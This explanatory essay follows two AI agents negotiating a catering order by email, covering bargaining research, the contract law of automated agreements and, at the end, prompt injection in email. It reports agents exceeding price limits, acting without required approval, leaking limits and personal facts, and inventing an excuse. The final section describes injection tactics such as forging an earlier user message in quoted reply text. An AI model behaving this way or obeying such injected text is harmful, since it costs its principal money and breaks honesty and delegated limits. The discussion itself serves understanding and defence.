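Lee's offer of £9 a lunch turns the thread into a negotiation. Until then, the two agents exchanged facts, such as the date and the number of people. Now each message can change what somebody pays. Dana's agent could accept, ask for £8.50 or promise final numbers by 7 May. Lee's firm may start buying food relying on that promise, whether or not it legally binds Dana.

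Suppose Dana would pay up to £10 a lunch, and Lee's firm loses money below £8. Economists call these limits reservation prices. If the buyer's limit is b, the seller's is s and they agree on a price p, the buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s. At £9 each side gains £1 a lunch, or £200 on the whole order. If Dana's limit were £7.50, no price would suit both sides, and the agents should stop bargaining.

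Over many negotiations, an agent's average gain for its principal is

chance of a deal × average gain when there is a deal

How often an agent closes a deal is a poor measure of how well it bargains. An agent that reaches a deal in 90% of negotiations and gains £150 per deal averages £135 per negotiation, while one that reaches a deal in 60% and gains £220 per deal averages £132. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in simulated price negotiations. The leading models closed nearly every possible deal, but they differed in how much they gained and how well they kept to the rules, including their own price limits.

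Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, from May 2026, found much the same in simulated purchases and meeting requests. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed nearly all the tasks but often accepted a poor price or an inconvenient time. Telling them to act in the user's best interest helped, but not enough.

### Instructions that leave too much out

Dana's one-line request contains no budget. Her agent has to ask for one, guess, or treat any price as acceptable.

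Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how agents bargain when people give them few instructions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then had $100 and a week to trade with the others on Slack. Nobody could step in or approve a deal. In the version that was carried out for real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

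One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but the agent apparently had no information about what he had at home. Dana's agent could make the same kind of mistake if a colleague had already booked another caterer by phone.

Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, excused a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model was imitating a person writing online. The excuse did no harm, but an agent that wrote "our usual caterer charges £8" would be making a false statement in Dana's name.

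### Agents that settle too soon

An agent that tries to please may also be too agreeable towards the other side. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and a statistical program in the same bargaining game. The program pushed for the largest gain and often rejected offers. People made concessions because they wanted a fair result, while the language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers.

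Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had buyer and seller agents haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. They tested nine models and five budgets, which ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. Buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, although they had been told to get the lowest. Average discounts varied by nearly 9 percentage points across the budgets. Part of that gap probably comes from the set-up, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. Still, Dana might pay more if she told her agent "up to £12" than if she said "up to £10".

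Agents also tend to take whichever offer arrives first. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where customers' agents searched for businesses, asked them questions and paid for orders. When several similar businesses made proposals, the agents chose the first one 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. The third proposal often had almost no chance. If Lee's agent replies within a minute and a cheaper caterer replies after lunch, Dana's agent may never consider the cheaper quote.

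This weakens the argument that an agent should write to ten caterers because the requests cost almost nothing. In the simulated market, customers did worse when their agents saw 100 search results instead of three. The loss was 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the agents still contacted only a few businesses.

In the same market, however, two of the models came close to the best possible result when they had a good shortlist. Even with ordinary search, the leading models did better than a customer who picked the cheapest suitable menu without checking for extras such as parking. The models were from 2025, and Dana can keep her agent from rushing to the first offer by telling it to wait until Friday and then compare all the quotes.

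Friendliness can help a negotiating agent. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between them over a chair, a tenancy and a job. Agents with warmer instructions closed more deals but gained less from each. In the tenancy and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one point for another, the extra deals more than made up for the smaller gains. Dana needs lunch on a fixed date, so a better chance of a deal could easily be worth 20p a head.

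Following its instructions, the best all-round agent in the competition worked out its goals, an acceptable price range and what the other side probably wanted before it wrote anything. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for its own gains, and the agents it dealt with rated the experience highly. The reported results do not include how often agents broke a limit.

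### Going past the limit

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, buyers' agents exceeded their budgets in 0.4% to 11.8% of cases, depending on the model, and sellers' agents sold below cost in 0.3% to 7.9%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the highest rate of both. Buyers' agents overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price. The researchers deliberately included budgets that no seller should accept, so the overall rates may be higher than they would be in an ordinary mix of purchases.

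Most people also want something more complex than a single limit. Dana might let her agent accept anything up to £9, require it to ask her about prices between £9 and £10, and forbid anything higher. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested mandates of this kind with 17 models that anyone can download. The agents negotiated refunds, bills, rents and sales in 1,435 simulated scenarios, against a program that followed fixed bargaining rules. The table shows how often the agents failed their principals.

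| What the agent did | Example for Dana | Share of negotiations, from best to worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to terms beyond the limit | Pays £10.50 a lunch | 1–26% |
| Acted without the approval it needed | Accepts £9.75 without asking | 2–23% |
| Told the other side the limit | "We can't go above £10" | 2–80% |
| Revealed a weakness | "Nobody else can do the 14th" | 0–13% |
| Revealed a sensitive personal fact | Names a colleague's illness | 3–33% |

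At least one such failure occurred in 48% of the agreements the models reached. The best model got the right result with no failures in 75% of scenarios. A simple rule-following program did so in 92%, but its author knew how the scenarios worked.

Limits can also change during a negotiation. In 30% of the situations, the simulated principal tightened the limit at the third turn. Of the agreements that followed, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. Negotiating by email leaves more time for limits to change. Dana might cut the budget to £8.50 on Tuesday, and an agent working from Monday's notes might accept £9 on Wednesday.

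Liu tested no leading commercial models and ran most of the models with reasoning switched off, so the best agents of late 2026 would probably do better, though they may still need safeguards. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), which used GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, safeguards blocked 13 attempted trades. Eight came from negotiations in which the agents had the least information, five from those with partial information, and none from those with full information.

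An ordinary program can do this check by comparing the price with Dana's limit before any acceptance is sent. When Liu added such a program to a model, it prevented nearly all the unauthorised agreements. It didn't reduce disclosure, because it didn't check the text of the messages.

### Telling the other side the limit

In Liu's test, 16 of the 17 models revealed the limit more often than they broke it. The best model rarely revealed it, but did so when negotiating a credit from a broadband company that had offered $140. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would complain to the regulator unless they agreed "at or above $145". The company's side then settled at exactly $145.

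If Dana's agent writes that she can go up to £10, and Lee's agent then insists on £10, she pays £200 more than she would have at £9. Liu measured the same effect with the rule-following program, whose agreements secured an average of 70% of the available gain. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced that share to zero.

That is the worst case, because Liu's simulated opponent always took advantage of a disclosed limit, and real opponents may not. In *Project Deal*, an agent told to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy announced that it had up to $100 for a bicycle. The seller's agent asked for $75, and they settled on $65. (Everyone had the same $100 budget, so disclosing it revealed little.) But some of the sellers' agents that Zhu and colleagues tested asked for the budget early and then quoted a price close to it. Some buyers paid more than the retail price even though they knew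 what it was.

*Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (2026) used 149 email-writing tasks, each in a normal version and in one that pressed the agent for private details while looking like a legitimate request. To limit leaks, a second model rewrote the draft locally and a checker examined it before it went out. Fewer private details leaked, and the emails were still usable.

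A price limit is harder to filter than a passport number, because an agent can reveal it without stating it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) includes a rule that agents must not "reveal, confirm, narrow, or imply" private information that would help the other side. If Lee's agent asks whether £9.80 is within budget, a truthful "yes" reveals that the limit is at least £9.80.

The offers themselves can also give the limit away. Suppose Dana's agent offers £8, then £9, £9.50 and £9.75. Each increase is half the one before, so the offers are heading for

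8 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 10

Lee's agent could work out Dana's limit from those four numbers. Liu's test did not count this kind of leak.

The surest protection is for Dana not to give her agent the real limit. If she tells it the limit is £9.50, a leak costs her at most £100 compared with a price of £9. But the agent might then turn down £9.75, which she would have accepted, so it should bring any offer above £9.50 to her before refusing it.

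### When one side has the better agent

Dana and Lee may also have agents of different quality. Zhu and colleagues compared negotiations between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with negotiations in which one side used a weaker model. Buyers with the weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with the weaker agent received 7% to 14% less. The average price was about $1.4 million, so these figures mostly reflect the houses in the sample and could be quite different for catering.

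*Project Deal* secretly tested the same question in two additional runs of the market. Each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did, and the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

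The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. Dana would be in the same position, because she can't see what price a better agent would have got her. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that contests between people's agents are a new source of inequality for similar reasons.

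Telling a weak agent to be tough may not help. Some participants in *Project Deal* asked for hard bargaining, and Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold or what they paid. Instructions did make a large difference in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, where every agent used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and participants had days to test and refine what they wrote. Instructions that set out a plan for the negotiation seem to help more than a remark about style.

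The participants in *Project Deal* were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, so they may have been easy to satisfy. Most said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Many were glad to get rid of things they would never have bothered to advertise, which is a benefit even if a better agent would have got them a few dollars more.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

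The lunch order also affects Dana's other colleagues, and several of them might have agents that ask for changes to it. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied arrangements like this in 77 simulated scenarios, where users shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group food order or booking. They compared teams in which each user had their own agent to a setup in which a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone.

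The separate agents did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, even when they could message each other. With Claude Opus 5, they achieved 30% of the best possible result on the computing budget, compared with 64% for the coordinator. For the software queue, the figures were 81% and 92%. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

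Unread messages seem to explain much of the problem with the group orders. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent a message about the request, but it had that message in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it committed. It honoured the request in 56% to 68% of cases when the message was in view, and in 19% to 36% when it was not. Agents also overrode a colleague's request at least once in most runs, and in more than half the runs with Claude models, at least one agent made an unsupported claim about someone. Paliskara and colleagues do not show that either behaviour caused the poor results.

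One remedy was a program that blocked the order until the agent had read all its waiting messages. It fixed 73% of the failed runs with Opus 5, while just rerunning them fixed 46%. Putting one agent in charge of placing the order did no better than rerunning them. An email agent could use the same check. Before accepting Lee's offer for 200 lunches, Dana's agent would look for new mail about the order and find the colleague's note that only 150 people are coming.

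Separate agents don't necessarily do worse than a coordinator. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's success rate was 84.3% without those instructions.

Dana and Lee could also share an agent. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) tested a neutral model that holds a short conversation with the two sides and owes duties to both, and reported that this improved their results. In the lunch order, such an agent could see at once that any price between £8 and £10 would work. But it would have to know both limits, so Dana and Lee would each need to trust whoever ran it. One objection is that a company cannot be loyal to its users and its shareholders at the same time. This matters less if the company makes no money from what the two sides reveal.

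### From simulated markets to an inbox

None of these bargaining experiments took place by email. *Project Deal* ran on Slack, and the others were simulations. Email's slower pace gives Dana time to answer a question from her agent or collect several quotes before choosing, but it also leaves more time for budgets to change. If her agent discloses her limit, it stays in the copied text below each reply. A second caterer can then read it if the agent forwards the thread.

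Most of the simulations also made it easier to tell when the agents had a deal than it is in email. Liu's agents had to label each move, for example as a proposal, an acceptance or a question for the principal. In *Magentic Marketplace*, each payment referred to a particular proposal. Zhu and colleagues let their agents write freely, but used another model, GPT-4o, to decide after each round whether the agents had a deal. Dana and Lee have no separate model to decide this. An email between their agents might only say "Sounds good, let's go with that", after a thread that contains two prices and three menus. The agents could interpret that sentence differently, and a program that checks prices might not find one in it.

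Anyone can also write to Lee's order address, including a competitor who only wants to learn the lowest price. Liu's negotiations ended after ten turns at most and Zhu's after thirty rounds, but a stranger can keep starting again from new addresses. Lee would probably become suspicious after the fifth enquiry in a morning about 200 lunches on 14 May, but an agent that treats each thread as a new customer would not.

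## When an agreement that nobody read is binding

An email that reads "Sounds good, let's go with that" can commit Dana even if her agent sent it and she never saw it. Courts in England, Singapore and other common-law countries judge agreement mainly by what a reasonable person in Lee's position would have understood from the messages, so what Dana privately intended usually doesn't matter. For the same reason, people who sign a contract without reading it normally have to keep to it.

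An offer is a proposal definite enough for a simple "yes" to complete the deal. Dana's first email only asks for a quote, so it is probably not an offer, but Lee's answer probably is, because it gives a number, a price and a date. Acceptance means agreeing to the offer as it stands. If Dana's agent replies with a changed term, the reply is a counter-offer, and there is no contract until Lee's side agrees to the change. People can also accept by what they do, for instance by delivering the food.

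Authority matters when one person deals on behalf of another. If Dana sets a limit of £10 and her human assistant orders lunches at £10.50, the order may still bind her, provided she had made it look as though the assistant could place orders. Lawyers call this apparent authority. Software has no legal personality, so the rules on automated contracts generally treat an AI agent as a tool of the person who uses it. An agent that exceeds its price limit, as some did in the bargaining experiments, is then more like a badly set machine than a disobedient employee, and Lee can't see how it was set.

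A mistake by one side rarely undoes a contract. The mistake has to concern a term of the deal, and the other side has to know about it. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) explained this rule in *Quoine v B2C2*, a case about trading programs, using an English dispute from 1871. A racehorse trainer had agreed to buy oats from a farmer, then refused them because they were new. The trainer could escape the contract only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought the farmer was promising old oats. It was not enough for the farmer to know that the trainer believed the oats were old.

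### Contracts that two programs make

The most explicit rule on unread agreements is section 14 of the American *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. It allows the parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The act is a model text that takes effect where a state enacts it. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have enacted it. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, for example, has the same wording on this point as the model.

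The Uniform Act defines an electronic agent as a program used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". An AI agent that replies to email fits that definition. The commissioners had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, but they foresaw software that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. In their view, a contract between two programs still involves human intention, which comes from the people who set up and used the programs.

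Under the act, a message counts as received when it enters the system that the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody looks at it. Lee's offer therefore reached Dana when it entered her mailbox. An automatic acknowledgement proves that a message arrived, but not that its contents match what the other side sent.

None of this guarantees a contract. The act only stops a court from rejecting one because it is electronic or because nobody reviewed it. In one of the commissioners' examples, A emails an offer to buy widgets for delivery next Tuesday, and B accepts by email. The agreement is unenforceable because neither message states a quantity, which the American rules on the sale of goods require. If the offer is for 100 widgets at $1,000, the two emails are enough.

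Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2005) sets a similar rule for contracts across borders. A contract formed by two automated message systems, or by one and a person, is not invalid merely because nobody reviewed what the systems did. The convention has been in force since March 2013.

The newest text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's commission on trade law adopted in July 2024. At that time, the older convention was in force in 18 states, and more than 30 states had enacted its main provisions (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law itself has no effect until a country enacts it. It covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input, so it almost certainly covers language models.

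Under article 7 of the Model Law, an agent's action counts as the action of the person who uses the agent for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. This holds even if the result was unexpected. Under article 10, using an automated system is no excuse for failing to comply with the law, and UNCITRAL intends this to cover breaking a contract. Dana could not defend a missed deadline simply by blaming her agent. She might have a claim against the company that supplied it, but the Model Law leaves that to other rules.

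If Dana and Lee are both in England, as the prices in pounds suggest, none of these texts applies directly. The American act is state law, the convention is for international contracts, and the Model Law would need legislation to take effect. An English court would apply the ordinary law of contract, which would probably also hold the user of a program to what the program agreed. In a 2007 English case that the Singapore Court of Appeal relied on, insurers had agreed to let brokers' software issue policies within set criteria. The policies bound the insurers even before the insurers knew about them.

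### When a person approves a draft unread

If Dana presses "send" on her agent's draft without reading it, the message is probably her own act under the Uniform Act. An electronic agent works without "review or action" by a person, and pressing a button is an action even if she reviewed nothing. On this reading, her agent is more like a word processor. One could object that the agent still composed the terms without review, and that the definition covers programs that respond independently "in whole or in part".

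Under the Model Law, the test is instead whether the system can act without a person's "necessary" review or intervention. UNCITRAL added "necessary" so that human oversight alone would not exclude a system from the law. An agent that could have sent the message itself is therefore still an automated system even if Dana approves its drafts. A tool that can only create drafts seems not to qualify, because it cannot send anything without her.

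The answer seldom changes whether Dana is bound, because she has either approved a message without reading it or used a tool that sent one, and both normally bind her. But it can change how she gets out of the deal. Section 10 of the Uniform Act protects an individual who makes an error when dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must notify the other party promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything received, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't agree to remove this protection.

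If Dana types 2,000 lunches instead of 200 and Lee's agent accepts at once, she can use the special rule. She can't if her own agent writes 2,000 and sends it, because the commissioners treat this as a system error and leave it mostly to the general law of mistake. If her agent writes 2,000 and she approves the draft unread, she could argue that approving it was her own error. The answer isn't obvious from the text, but Lee can avoid the dispute by having the receiving agent reply "2,000 lunches for £18,000, please confirm", because the special rule no longer helps Dana once she has had that chance to correct the number.

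| How the messages go out | Type of deal under the American act | Can Dana use the error rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents send unaided | Agent with agent | No, because she made no error herself |
| Dana approves an unread draft and Lee's agent sends unaided | Person with agent | Possibly, if approving it was her error and she had no chance to correct it |
| Both approve unread drafts | Probably person with person | Probably not, because she isn't dealing with an agent |

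In the last row, a court would probably treat the exchange as ordinary email between two people who didn't read what they sent. The commissioners thought people emailing each other needed less protection because they have more opportunity to correct an error before anybody acts on it. That assumption is weaker when neither person has read the messages.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

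No court appears to have ruled yet on a contract that two language-model agents made by email. The closest decision from a senior court is *Quoine v B2C2*, about trades on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. B2C2's trading program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, when it could get no market data. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine stopped the usual flow of orders. B2C2's program offered ether at its fallback price or just below, and Quoine's system accepted on behalf of two other traders. The 13 trades took place at about 250 times the market rate.

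Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms made completed orders irreversible. B2C2 sued, and the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld its claim for breach of contract by four judges to one. Quoine won its appeal against a separate finding of breach of trust. On the contract claim, the majority accepted that the traders had mistakenly believed the exchange would work properly, but found that this belief wasn't about a term of the contracts. The programs had traded at exactly the prices they were designed to trade at.

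No person knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority also had to decide whose knowledge of a mistake would matter. They considered what the programmer knew from the writing of the program until the contract was made, along with anything the person running the program learned in that time. They asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and meant to take advantage of that. B2C2's programmer had chosen the fallback price mainly to protect the firm in unusual conditions, so Quoine failed on this point too.

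Lord Mance dissented and would have let Quoine undo the trades. The programmer had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" as soon as he saw the trades the next morning. Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. The majority considered this kind of test artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without a person checking each deal and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

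Both views are hard to apply to Dana and Lee, because the majority reasoned about deterministic programs, and language models usually aren't deterministic. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The engineers who train a language model know nothing about Lee's lunches, so the person whose knowledge matters is more likely to be whoever instructs the agent and keeps it running.

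If Lee told the agent to accept orders from customers who had overlooked the deadline and then charge them the fee, that plan would count against Lee under the majority's test. But a language model might arrive at the same tactic without being told to. Nobody would then have planned to exploit a mistake, so the majority's test might not help Dana. Mance's test would still work, because it depends on what a reasonable caterer would have concluded from the emails.

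### When an agent gives false information

A company can be liable for what its agent says, even if the agent makes no contract. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave wrong information about claiming a reduced bereavement fare. When Air Canada refused a partial refund, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages, according to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

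Air Canada pointed out that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, but still lost, Business Law Today reports. The tribunal also understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission", in a passage quoted by the law firm Lerners.

If Lee's agent wrote that Dana could cancel free of charge until 12 May, *Moffatt v Air Canada* suggests that Lee could not simply point to different terms on the firm's website. But Moffatt had personally read the chatbot's answer and relied on it. If only Dana's agent read Lee's promise, Lee could argue that Dana hadn't relied on it. Dana would reply that her agent relied on it for her, which fits the idea that the agent is her tool. The decision carries limited weight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list for lawyers,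 Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem "only rather superficially".

### Does the cancellation fee bind Dana?

Dana's agent accepted Lee's offer based on a summary that left out both the 7 May deadline and the cancellation fee. It promised to send the final numbers on 10 May. Suppose Lee's agent answers "All confirmed for the 14th, thank you!", the training day falls through, and Dana cancels on 10 May. Lee then asks for a £900 fee.

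Lee's best argument is that Dana had the whole offer in her mailbox, with the fee in the body of a short message. She chose to rely on an agent that worked from summaries, and Lee could not have known what a summary on her side had left out. If relying on a summary were an excuse, anyone could escape an unwelcome term by arranging not to see it. The majority in *Quoine* also refused to give parties to an automated deal a "last look" they had not bargained for.

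Lee's case is stronger because the fee was in the email itself. Quoine had tried to rely on a clause that let it cancel trades at abnormal prices, but the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the clause wasn't part of the agreement because users had not had sufficient notice of it. If Lee had mentioned the fee only on a web page linked from the bottom of the email, Dana could make a similar objection.

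Dana's best argument is that her agent made a counter-offer, which doesn't depend on what she knew. Lee asked for the numbers by 7 May, and Dana's agent changed that term by offering them on 10 May. Lee's agent accepted the counter-offer by confirming the order. Lee is then in the same position as Dana, with a message in the mailbox that nobody read carefully. On this view, the fee applies only after 10 May, and Dana cancelled in time.

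Lee could respond that the reply accepted the offer first and mentioned 10 May only as a practical detail. Or the reply might have led to no contract at all, because Dana never met the condition attached to the price. A court would have to choose between at least these readings:

| Reading of the agent's reply | Is there a contract? | Does Dana owe the fee? |
|---|---|---|
| It accepted Lee's terms, and 10 May was a detail | Yes, with the 7 May deadline | Yes |
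| It was a counter-offer, which Lee's agent accepted | Yes, with 10 May as the deadline | No |
| The two sides never agreed on the date or met the condition | No | No |

The second reading fits the emails best. The deadline was an express condition of Lee's price, and a reasonable caterer would notice that the promised date was three days later. If Dana's agent had written only "Accepted, thank you", the first reading would be much stronger, and Dana would probably owe the fee even though neither she nor her agent had it in mind.

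Dana could also rely on mistake, but this would be harder. Her belief that there was no deadline concerns a term of the deal, which puts her in a better position than the traders in *Quoine*. She would still need to show that Lee knew about her mistake. Lee saw the summary "Dana accepts, numbers to follow on 10 May", which at least hinted at it. If Lee noticed the mistake before the agent confirmed the order, and kept quiet to collect the fee, Dana would have a strong case. If Lee noticed only afterwards, that knowledge would come too late to help her under the majority's approach. Singapore's courts can also grant relief where the other side only should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably, but the Singapore Court of Appeal read the English authorities as suggesting that England has no such rule.

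Lee could also argue that Dana's real mistake was assuming her summaries were complete. That would be a mistake about how well her software worked, much like the traders' belief that the exchange would not fail.

Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries can choose to leave out, could give Dana another defence. Lee could not rely on an action by Dana's agent if Dana could not reasonably have expected it and Lee knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. UNCITRAL notes that a party could use the rule to exclude a single term as well as a whole contract. But Dana would struggle to show that she could not reasonably have expected a summary to miss a detail, because that is an ordinary failure and suppliers of email assistants warn users to check the output.

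The offer says "a cancellation fee applies" but doesn't state the amount, so even if Lee wins, Lee can't just set the fee at £900 afterwards. A court might allow a reasonable amount or decide that the clause is too vague to enforce.

Removing the clause altogether would not necessarily help Dana. It implies that she can cancel free of charge before the deadline. Without it, there may be a plain contract for 200 lunches, and if she cancels, she has to compensate Lee for the loss. Suppose the lunches would cost Lee £8 each, or £1,600 in total, and by 10 May the firm has spent £600 of that on food it can't use elsewhere. Cancelling saves Lee the other £1,000, so the loss is

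£1,800 − £1,000 = £800

Dana is therefore better off arguing that the cancellation clause applies with her agent's date than arguing that she never agreed to it.

### Terms that the parties can agree in advance

Firms that deal with each other often can settle these questions in a framework contract, which sets the rules for later orders. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) drafted clauses for this purpose with UNCITRAL in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*. They offer the clauses as a quicker solution than legislation, which they expect to take time. The text is a working draft, and the European Law Institute, which runs the project, had not adopted it as of 28 May 2026.

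In the draft, neither side may challenge a deal solely because no human supervised the agent, and each side bears the effects of what its own agent does. The parties can make an exception for an "unexpected outcome", for which the draft offers three definitions. The first covers actions outside the purposes or limits in the framework contract, the second covers actions the parties could not reasonably have expected from that kind of system, and the third covers actions that depart from the settings the system's user chose in accordance with the contract.

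The choice of definition would matter if Dana's agent paid £10.50 a lunch when she had set a limit of £10. If the framework contract allows orders up to £5,000, the £2,100 order is within its limits. Such an order is probably also reasonable to expect, since agents sometimes overspend. Only the definition based on Dana's settings would clearly help her, provided the contract let her set a price limit. That definition would also leave Lee at risk of breaking a limit without being able to see it.

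Some versions of the clause require a party that wants to disown an agent's action to give notice promptly, and in one of them the action stands if the notice is late. That rule is hard on people who read only summaries, because they may not discover the problem until the invoice arrives. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner also acknowledge that a framework contract is usually too much trouble for a single transaction, such as a lunch order.

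### What "subject to confirmation" would change

For a single order, Dana can do more with two sentences at the top of every message her agent sends:

> This message comes from Dana's AI agent, which cannot place orders. There is no order until Dana confirms it herself by email.

A reasonable caterer who received this could not treat "Sounds good" as a final acceptance. This holds even if Lee's agent leaves the sentences out of its summary, because the rule that can hold Dana to an unread fee also applies to Lee and the unread reservation. The statutes on automated contracts wouldn't override the reservation. The Model Law protects a contract from challenge when the only objection is that no person was involved, and UNCITRAL gives a contractual requirement for human involvement as an example of a different, valid objection.

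The shorter phrase "subject to confirmation" is riskier because it leaves unclear who has to confirm what. Lee's offer already uses "confirm" for the number of lunches. If Dana's agent later writes "Confirmed, 200", Lee could reasonably think this completes the order. The wording should name Dana as the person who must confirm, and her agent should not be able to send the confirmation for her. This protects her only if she reads the message before approving it.

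If Dana never confirms but lets Lee's staff deliver the lunches and her colleagues eat them, a court would probably find that she had accepted by her conduct, despite the wording. Lee would be unwise to buy the food on that basis, and should have the agent ask for Dana's confirmation before 7 May.

Lee can reduce the risk too, by stating the fee as a sum and asking for a reply that repeats it, such as "I accept the £300 fee for cancelling after 7 May". A bare "yes" would then not complete the order. If Dana's agent has left the fee out of a summary, it will have to go back to the offer to give the right reply. If it does repeat the fee, Dana will find it hard to argue that the fee wasn't part of the deal.

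Delaying the contract can hurt Dana too, because Lee can raise the price or sell 14 May to somebody else until she confirms. Under English law, Lee could normally withdraw the offer even after promising to keep it open until 7 May, unless Dana had given something in return for that promise. Paying Lee £50 to hold the date and the price would give her time to read the offer.

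## How text in a message can steer the agent that reads it

Dana can tell her agent never to confirm an order on its own, but the agent also reads incoming emails, and one might claim that she has already approved the order. If the agent acts on that claim, the claim is a prompt injection, which is text that an AI system takes as an instruction even though its principal never gave it.

### Why the model can't separate mail from instructions

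A language model works on one continuous text, so when Dana asks for a summary, the software joins her request to Lee's email. Developers train these models to follow instructions in ordinary language, so the model may also follow instructions in the email. Microsoft (2025) calls this problem, known as prompt injection, an "inherent risk" of how the models work. A sender can hide text from people while leaving it readable to software.

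One remedy is to mark all outside text with special characters and tell the model not to obey anything marked. Microsoft developed a method of this kind, called Spotlighting, and says it makes attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out.

Perfect marking would still leave a problem, because useful email is full of requests. Dana's agent should act on Lee's "confirm the numbers by 7 May". Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that the agent has to judge whether a request is legitimate. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed some authority for a reply, such as a company policy, and the other didn't. Two filters for injected text could barely tell them apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

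The researchers also gave the emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, still sent a reply to 54% of the emails that claimed authority and 50% of the others. A version trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88% and 85%.

In another test, one model wrote emails to mislead an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revised them after each failure. It obtained an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The attacking model had the advantage of seeing the assistant's instructions and making up to 45 attempts per scenario, but its best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

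The most common tactic was to invent an earlier message from the user. This is easy in email because mail programs copy old messages below a reply, and the sender can edit the copy. Dana's agent could compare the copy with her sent mail, which a stranger can't alter.

Some claims have no such record. Suppose a genuine message and a forged one look identical to the agent, which acts on such messages with probability q. It then obeys the forgery with probability q and ignores the genuine request with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates always add up to

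q + (1 − q) = 1

More caution only replaces one error with the other. To reduce both, the agent needs evidence that the forger can't copy, such as an answer from Dana. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that such identical pairs always exist, since that depends on what the agent can check.

### Anyone can write to an inbox

Lee's order address has to accept mail from strangers because it takes orders from new customers. Some mail from strangers already targets software. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

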